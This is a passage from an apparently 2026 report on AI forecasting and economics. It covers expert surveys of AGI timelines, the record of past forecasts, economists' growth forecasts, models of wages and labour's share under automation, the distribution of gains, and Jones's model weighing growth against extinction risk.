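| Research results | Each discovery keeps getting more expensive | Results grow with computing power instead of staff numbers | No general improvement |

Shenk concluded that the sceptics were winning "on points", but stressed that optimists had also made predictions about later years. The wage test is hard to interpret because retraining or a shortage of nurses can also change pay. Adoption figures depend on how users are counted, since a company where one employee occasionally uses a chatbot and a company that has handed a whole department to AI agents can both count as users.

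Growth figures can test only some of the forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, which would raise it from its 2007–2019 rate to about 3%. Several years at 3% would support that forecast, but one strong quarter would not. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be too small to detect in these data. Korinek and Suh's 18% growth would be obvious within a quarter or two, and it has not started.

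The evidence has changed most in research since May. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, and METR found that it has probably sped up AI research. In both fields, researchers can test ideas on a computer. Shenk's other measures, such as the success rate of clinical trials and the time from starting a project to filing a patent, will take longer to change, and they are more closely tied to the kind of progress that would raise output across the economy.

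## Surveys and expert judgement on dates and on growth

Statistics and share prices can't yet show when AGI will arrive or how much it will change growth, so many people rely on expert judgement. Experts' dates for AGI range from a few years away to the next century, but most of their growth forecasts are close to the usual rates in rich countries.

### AI researchers' dates since 2016

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, led by Katja Grace. Their answers gave dates of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

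The survey assigned these two questions to different researchers at random, so the 69-year gap can't come from one group being more cautious. One likely reason is that the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, including one the researcher expected to be among the last to be automated. A specific job probably seems harder to automate than "every task" in the abstract.

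A year earlier, the dates in the same survey were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the date for occupations moved by 48 years.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that people who answered surveys in both 2016 and 2019 moved their combined date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. This shift is hidden if the 2016 survey's median of 2058 is compared only with the median of 2060 from researchers newly contacted in 2019.

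Each headline date depends partly on how the analyst processes the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst then fits a curve to each set and combines the curves. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 5% chance within ten years, 15% within twenty and 30% within forty. The researcher has not named a median, so the analyst must extrapolate one. Extending the last two points in a straight line gives a median of 67 years, while assuming a constant chance each year gives 75.

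### The expert panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people about AI, which makes changes in their views easier to see. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do them better than 90% of professionals in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

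The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The median expert's date of 2050 for an even chance of AGI excludes the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Someone who held all the median expert's views would therefore put the overall chance at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds around 2057.

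The AI Futures Project's forecasters put a 35–65% chance on a more capable system arriving before 2028, one that matches top experts rather than one that only outperforms nine out of ten professionals. Different definitions therefore can't explain why the two groups' forecasts are decades apart. The LEAP panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, but the gap was already large then.

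The panel's other answers suggest that its experts don't believe the recent trend will last. They expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave even odds of it reaching 8 hours by 2030. That implies one doubling every two and a half years or more, whereas METR's 50% horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months. A model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, models would get from there to 8 hours in early 2027.

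The panel's expectations have begun to rise. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals changed their ratings little.

Wording also caused trouble in LEAP's first wave, which asked what percentage of panelists would eventually say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched the world of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities. But someone certain that about a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), after readers objected.

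### Forecasting websites and individual forecasters

In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record, put AGI about 50 years away. By early 2025, their median forecast was around 2031. The site's main AGI question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so the forecast date depends partly on robotics.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same event, the arrival of AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Metaculus, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier again.

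The forecasters may have moved their dates together because they were all watching the same models, but they also read one another's work. If ten people change their dates after the same report, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. FutureSearch also notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their dates will move next. If they expect to have an earlier date next month, they should already have it today.

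METR's report on Anthropic prompted another round of revised forecasts in November. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that AGI was not right around the corner, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Tadepalli thinks people are changing their dates too quickly, and many of them did so based on one partly redacted report.

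These statements are about different events:

| Who | Forecast made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (median) |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Legg | Late 2025 | AI does the cognitive tasks most people can do | 50% by 2028 |
| Altman | Late 2025 | Models do things that people can't | Would be surprised if not by 2030 |
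| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI could take over | Possible within 6–12 months |

Christiano gives his date as a warning about what is possible, not as a median estimate. Altman's statement, which Fortune reported, sets a standard that is easy to meet, because AI has since found mathematical proofs that people had failed to find.

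Company leaders often don't clearly define what they are predicting. In August 2023, Amodei expected "human-level" AI in two to three years, and later that year Altman thought AGI could be four or five years away, according to TIME. Amodei's forecast range ended in August 2026. In the original interview, he was describing a model that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour of conversation. Today's models arguably pass that test, though they would fail most definitions of AGI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said superintelligence is "in sight", a claim that can't be checked without a date or a definition.

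### How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to score most forecasts of AGI, but many forecasts of smaller steps have reached their target dates. The first three figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and the rest from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
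|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

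Most of the forecasts that missed were too cautious, by a little for 2025 and by a lot for mathematics. The researchers' date of 2054 came from a survey in December 2024, less than two years before AI solved such a problem. LEAP's experts did better but were still too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million reward.

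Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed correctly expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd joined the LEAP panel that summer and forecast only 32% for a year later, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

Todd says one of his mistakes was expecting progress to slow about halfway to its pre-2024 pace. Superforecasters do well in geopolitics partly because they assume things will mostly continue as before, which may be why they underestimated AI the most. However, the LEAP superforecasters now expect faster progress on METR's benchmark than the experts do. They expect a time horizon of 8 hours at 80% reliability by 2028.

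Older forecasts show less bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that the researchers had expected six too early and six too late. So experts don't always underestimate AI, and the errors since 2024 may not continue.

A 2022 tournament suggests that superforecasters' dates for AGI were inconsistent with their other forecasts about AI. They gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the experts gave 16%. Participants also forecast some of the quantities that determine how fast AI can grow. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts these forecasts into an Epoch AI model that estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need. The model gave a 53% chance using the superforecasters' inputs and 65% using the experts'. The model may well be wrong, but its result for the superforecasters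 was 14 times the probability they gave directly.

Company leaders seem to have a poor record when their forecasts are graded only as right or wrong. As of September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions and found four wrong. These included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

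Todd found that what leaders expected in six months generally happened in six to 18 months. The two results are compatible, because a yes-or-no score counts a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. By October 2026, for example, AI was writing most of Google's production code. The ledger also consists of the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than average.

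AI's pioneers were wrong by much more. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, who said in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The archive lists only mistakes, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. But Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, so expertise alone is a poor guarantee of an accurate forecast.

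The record supports expecting somewhat more progress on benchmarks over the next year or two than the median expert does, and somewhat less than company leaders do. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because models may keep beating forecasts on tests with checkable answers and still take a long time to learn the rest of a job.

### What five groups expect for growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about growth directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

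Each person first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

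An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents then forecast US growth, both overall and on the assumption that each description came true. The paper groups the company staff and policy researchers together as AI experts:

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 if progress is rapid |
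|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years to each date. No group forecast growth close to 30%, even when told to assume rapid progress. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

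Their 2.5% forecast is only slightly above the recent average of 2.4%, though official and private forecasts for the next few years are mostly around 2%. Economists most often explained why better AI would change so little by pointing to slow and uneven adoption, with electricity and personal computers as examples. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) also lists trade wars, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips among their reasons. Those with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

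The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth is hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario. If growth were 3.3% and rose to 3.5%, the economy in 2050 would be about 40% larger than with steady growth of 2%. In the simple bottleneck model with an elasticity of 0.5, limitlessly productive AI would produce that gain by taking over 29% of tasks, even if none of the displaced workers moved to other work. Yet the economists were imagining AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, and they expected it to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050. Their forecast therefore holds only if companies hand over work very slowly for two decades or something else cancels much of the gain.

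The economists and AI experts were also far from sure. In the rapid case, the median economist's range for 2050, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was 1% to 7%. For the AI experts, it was 2.3% to 9.3%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their answers too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. Respondents also had less at stake than Moll and MacAskill have in their bet, since the survey offered prizes for well-argued explanations, not for accuracy.

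### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Cunningham compiled growth forecasts and concluded that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how the economy would respond. Karger and colleagues measured the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion.

They first used each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles to draw a full range of possible growth rates, and then pooled the ranges. The total variation splits exactly into four parts:

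| Source of variation in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth, even for a given pace of AI progress | 79% | 75% |
| Economists disagree about growth for a given pace of AI progress | 16% | 19% |
| Each economist is unsure how fast AI will progress | 5% | 5% |
| Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about the effects of AI on the economy.

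The last row is so low because economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. They disagree widely about its likelihood, with a quarter giving it a chance of 20% or more and another quarter giving it 6.7% or less. But moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall growth forecast by just 0.13 points. If they expected rapid progress to add 15 points, the same disagreement would change the forecast by 2 points a year.

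The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI will have a modest effect. Disagreement about AI can't matter much for growth forecasts among people who share that belief, but it would matter more than anything else among people who expect fully capable AI to bring explosive growth. Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed, but their result doesn't show that Cunningham is wrong about the gap between economists and AI companies.

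The descriptions also hide some disagreement about AI. "Rapid" covers everything from AI that just meets the description to full superintelligence, so two people who assume rapid progress may picture very different machines. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is limited, because respondents' written explanations mostly describe similar abilities. The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress into one case, which hides disagreement between the two.

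The survey provides a more direct test of Cunningham's view. If economists and company leaders disagreed only about AI, economists who assumed very capable AI should have forecast growth near the 10–15% that Amodei has suggested. Their forecast for 2050 rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, less than a seventh of the way to 10%. They might have raised it further if asked to assume superintelligence instead of the rapid-progress scenario, but a good part of the disagreement must still be about economics. LEAP respondents in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than the economists had, but forecast nearly the same growth.

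Coey traces the disagreement largely to weak links, which fits the survey's explanations well. People at AI companies may assume that AI will soon do the remaining tasks too. Evidence about how quickly AI spreads to slow and heavily regulated industries would be more useful than more benchmark results, which would not change either side's mind.

### Fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Ten of them, including those by economists at the OECD, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Goldman Sachs, lie between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points. Two more are 2.5 and 2.8 points, and the highest two are 18 points (Korinek and Suh) and 30 points (Epoch AI).

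The agreement among the low estimates carries less weight because several of them draw on Acemoglu's work. The IMF's estimate for Europe uses his formula and his figures for adoption and cost savings. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also uses his adoption figure, and the European Central Bank's estimate uses his framework. If his inputs are out of date, several of the other estimates probably are too.

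Some of the high estimates describe what would follow from an assumption, rather than predict what will happen. Epoch AI's 30% is what the GATE model produces with its default settings, and Ege Erdil, who led the work, said he did not expect such growth in the US within ten years. Korinek and Suh's 18% is conditional on AI being able to do all work within 20 years. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after most businesses have adopted AI, whenever that is. Averaging the 14 numbers would therefore mix predictions with conditional estimates.

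### Who answers, and what they gain

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that someone who is very optimistic about current methods is more likely to join a company that is trying to build AGI. AI company staff would then work there partly because they were already optimistic, so their optimism would prove little even if none of them had any money at stake.

Company leaders also have a financial incentive to predict superintelligence soon, since doing so helps them raise money. But Todd estimates that their forecasts of AI capabilities have come true about a year late at worst, so this incentive is a reason to add some months to their dates but a poor reason to replace them with 2050. Nobody can correct their growth forecasts in the same way, because none of the forecast dates have arrived.

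Surveys of economists have their own selection problem. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 121 (2.5%) made up the final sample of economists, company staff and policy researchers. The 69 economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the paper's list of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and region made little difference, but Karger and colleagues couldn't adjust for what those who declined think about AI.

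The AI experts' answers suggest that company leaders' growth forecasts are high even within their own field. Assuming rapid progress, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3% by 2050, about half of Amodei's lower figure. This evidence is weak because the group includes only 27 people from AI companies and half of its members work in policy.

Forecasters have been much more accurate about the economy than about AI itself. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This isn't evidence for the economists over the optimists, though, because people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s also expected an ordinary economy in 2026.

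## Whether fast growth would leave people better off

Output per person is an average. If an economy of 100 people doubles its output and one person receives the whole increase, the average doubles while 99 people are no better off. Most people live mainly on wages, their own or a relative's, so how much they gain from fast growth depends first on what happens to wages when machines can do the work.

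### Wages as machines take over tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing gets cheaper, machines become able to do harder tasks, but companies still have to build the machines. Automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, while investment raises them because a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human tasks scarcer and more valuable.

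They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which gives

output = 0.5 / (a² / K + (1 − a)² / L)

where a is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and L is labour. The simulation starts with a at 61%, K at 4.6 and L at 1. The wage is the extra output from a little more labour. The formula applies until a reaches K / (K + L), or 82% with the initial stock. Beyond that point there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people do some of those tasks too, and a worker earns no more than a machine would. These are the resulting wages, as multiples of the starting wage:

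| Share of tasks machines can do | Same stock of machines | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.00 | 1.46 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 1.56 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 1.19 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With ten times as many machines, workers earn almost five times the starting wage if 10% of tasks are left to them, but only about a third of the starting wage if no tasks are left. Good wages during most of the transition are therefore poor evidence about wages at the end.

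Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | A sudden wave, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

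In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat at 64% below their starting level. Cunningham's figure of 85% is presumably the drop from a higher wage just before the collapse.

If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on the pace of automation. With the parameters in Korinek and Suh's model, long-run wage growth is fastest, at 18% a year, when companies automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year. When they automate 15%, wages grow by 6% a year, and when they automate more than 18%, wages collapse because companies can't build machines quickly enough to keep labour scarce. These thresholds depend on the very high investment rate that also produces the model's 18% growth. With ordinary saving, wages would collapse at a much slower pace of automation.

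Projected wages also depend on other assumptions. If land and minerals have a weight of 10% in production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, better technology makes workers as well as machines more productive, and wages can rise again after a collapse. People might also keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans.

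A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, it would maximise wage growth by leaving automation alone until year 14 and then holding it back. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all of what it could have produced. A government that can tax machines would do better to allow automation and share the proceeds, so the case for slowing automation to protect wages is strongest where nobody expects the proceeds to be shared.

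### Labour's share of income

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the long-run state of an economy in which machines can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Some work, probably including energy, logistics and science, is a bottleneck, so growth can't continue without more of it. Other work, such as crafts and live performance, is supplementary, and the economy can keep growing without more of it.

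Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some of the supplementary work may never go to machines, because people do it cheaply enough. In both cases, the cost of the computing needed to do the same work limits pay. If the computing needed to do an accountant's job costs $20,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant much more than that.

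The most that labour can earn in total is fixed while output grows, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Labour gets at most one eleventh of income if machines supply ten times as much effective work as people do, and at most 0.1% if they supply a thousand times as much.

Restrepo still finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always leave for a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much by staying. The accountant's pay may fall to $20,000, but the goods that machines make also get cheaper.

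Restrepo's model is compatible with Korinek and Suh's, although their results look like opposites. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one that has no machines able to replace workers and no other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is exactly what a worker would produce with no machines. Today's workers earn almost three times as much in that model, because they work with machines that can't yet replace them. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain from going from today's partial automation to full automation, and they consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than he does.

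Restrepo's argument also requires that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers who left for a zone without AGI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. Tenants would not necessarily benefit from that rise, because they pay rent rather than receive it.

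The effect on workers depends on how automation unfolds as well as on its end result. If a shortage of chips limits automation, Restrepo finds that workers move gradually to other tasks and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and the limit is the quality of algorithms, pay can drop suddenly when a machine becomes able to do the last task in someone's job. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, since some jobs need far more computing than others.

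### Infrastructure, ownership and power

Altman's answer to inequality is to build enough infrastructure to stop AI becoming "mostly a tool for rich people" (Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). In March 2026 he was still arguing for vast data centres to make intelligence "too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2026).

He is right that access depends on the supply of chips. If there are only enough for a million AI doctors, the richest patients will probably get them. But cheap AI can also hurt workers. In Restrepo's model, once machines can do everything in someone's job, that person's wage falls along with the price of computing. More data centres would then make AI doctors affordable but reduce the income of people whose work AI can do.

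Income also depends on who owns the machines. Suppose output rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages would fall by 17%, and the owners of capital would receive 95% of the much larger output. Yet if a government could collect a tax of just 10% of output and share it equally, each person would receive as much as today's average output per person.

Several writers have discussed ways to share the gains from AI. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. O'Neill and colleagues call for a wealth tax and a basic income. According to The Decoder, Amodei also discusses a basic income, as well as help for poorer countries. A country with no data centres or AI companies would have little to tax, so national redistribution would not help its citizens.

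Governments may be able to afford to share the proceeds, but whether they would is less certain. Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can fight, administer and earn revenue, rulers no longer need that cooperation. People could then lose their influence even if elections continue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", comparing it to oil states whose governments can live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens.

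The oil comparison gives some support to both sides. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, saved the wealth in a public fund. Many countries with weaker institutions did much worse. Pensions are also a reason for hope, since retired people do little paid work but have kept their pensions in most democracies by voting. However, they live among workers who expect to retire, and nobody knows whether voters could defend such payments if almost everyone depended on them. Altman's plan for more infrastructure doesn't address this problem.

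### What output leaves out

Even if everyone shares in the growth, measured output can poorly reflect how much better off they are. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero while its benefit is immense.

Suppose people buy a million legal letters a year from lawyers at $500 each. AI then writes them for $1, and people ask for 20 million. Spending on letters falls from $500 million to $20 million, but existing buyers save $499 per letter, and many other people get letters they couldn't have afforded before. If demand rises evenly as the price falls, customers gain about $5.2 billion a year. Real output will reflect much of this gain if statisticians treat the AI letter as a cheaper version of the lawyer's letter. But if people get their letters through a general chatbot subscription, the statistics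 may show little more than a decline in legal services.

Measured output can also overstate the gain. Suppose parents buy every child a hundred extra hours of excellent AI tutoring, mainly to get them into a few famous universities. The tutoring counts as output, and the children may learn something useful, but the universities admit the same number of students, so the advantage the parents paid for cancels out. Status goods such as these university places stay scarce however much an economy produces. Land in popular areas also stays scarce, as does human attention, which limits how many songs or films a person can enjoy.

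Ruan adds that AI systems can shape the wants they satisfy. If an app makes people lonelier and then sells them companionship, revenue rises while their lives get worse. Ruan proposes to judge progress by people's lasting ability to live well, including their health, relationships and control over their own lives. Ruan deliberately gives no formula, so the theory can't be used to calculate how much growth would be worth giving up for any of these.

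O'Neill and colleagues go further and argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, though this is disputed. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that reported happiness kept rising with income for most Americans, with roughly equal gains for each doubling. Even on that evidence, the tenth doubling of income requires 512 times as much extra money as the first but adds about the same happiness. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a review in which half of the studies of AI and wellbeing reported positive findings and half reported negative ones. The most positive findings concerned income, thinking skills and health, and the most negative concerned inequality, relationships and employment.

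Work gives people a sense of being needed as well as pay. Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Some people would feel that loss badly, but others already dislike their jobs, and a high enough income would let them choose how to spend their time.

### Amodei's case for health and science

The strongest case for prosperity rests on what AI could discover. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argues that AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and says millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

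Biology is his best-developed example. He expects AI to achieve in that time what human biologists would have done in the next 50 to 100 years. He reasons that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that the same researchers often make several of them. This suggests that a shortage of talent limits progress, and that much more talent could produce ten times as many such discoveries. He predicts that AI could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and treat most mental illnesses. He also thinks it could double the human lifespan to about 150.

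Amodei says progress would not be even faster because cells and animals take time to grow, good data are often missing, and laws and habits slow down trials. He expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, for example by designing drugs so effective that small trials can show they work. This is plausible for infections and many cancers, where doctors can see results within months or a few years.

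The prediction about lifespan is much weaker. Amodei calls another doubling "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But as he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Another doubling would require slowing ageing itself, and researchers would need decades to confirm that a treatment lets people live to 150, unless they found a reliable early sign that it was working.

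He is less confident about everything outside the laboratory. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of about 20% a year, but he is unsure that AI can overcome corruption and other human obstacles. He says distributing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. He thinks AI will eventually become so effective and cheap that the present economic system will no longer make sense, and that a basic income will be only part of the solution.

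Amodei has a financial interest in optimism, but the health argument is still stronger than most arguments that AI will bring prosperity, because a cure is valuable to people of any income and often becomes cheap once its patent expires. It also depends less on wages than the rest of the optimistic case, since people who have lost their jobs would still benefit from a cheap vaccine.

### The cost of delay

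If AI halved death rates, delaying it by a year would mean about 30 million more deaths, since about 60 million people die each year. If it also raised annual growth from 2% to 10%, the same delay would leave incomes about 7% lower in every later year for as long as the fast growth lasted.

Those 30 million people are about 0.4% of the world's population. On a simple count of people alive today, waiting a year would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Counting years of life rather than lives lowers this figure, because most people who die of ordinary causes are old and would gain fewer extra years than a young person would lose. Counting future generations lowers it much further. The figure also assumes that AI would certainly and immediately halve death rates.

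### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, turns this trade-off into a model. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a small risk of killing everyone. It is worth continuing for another year as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life < growth

Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of roughly $40,000. He then considers two annual risks, which he says he made up for illustration. If the risk is 1%, the cost is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should stop immediately.

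If the risk is 1%, people should stop once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. How soon that happens depends on θ from the formula for interest rates, which Jones calls γ. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if θ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2 and an eighth as much if it is 3.

| θ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
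|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The answer changes so much because consumption can improve life only up to a limit when θ is above 1. With θ at 2, a year of life today is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. Risking everything to gain at most a sixth is worthwhile only if the risk is low. The gain is even smaller because incomes would have grown by about 2% a year anyway.

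In a second version, people face a single decision. They can use AI and accept a one-off risk of extinction, or never use it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
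| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and the second century of life is worth about as much as the first. The case for taking risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. O'Neill and colleagues note that 38% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. With θ at 2, a 10% risk is twice what faster growth alone would justify, but only about a third of what would be acceptable if AI also halved death rates.

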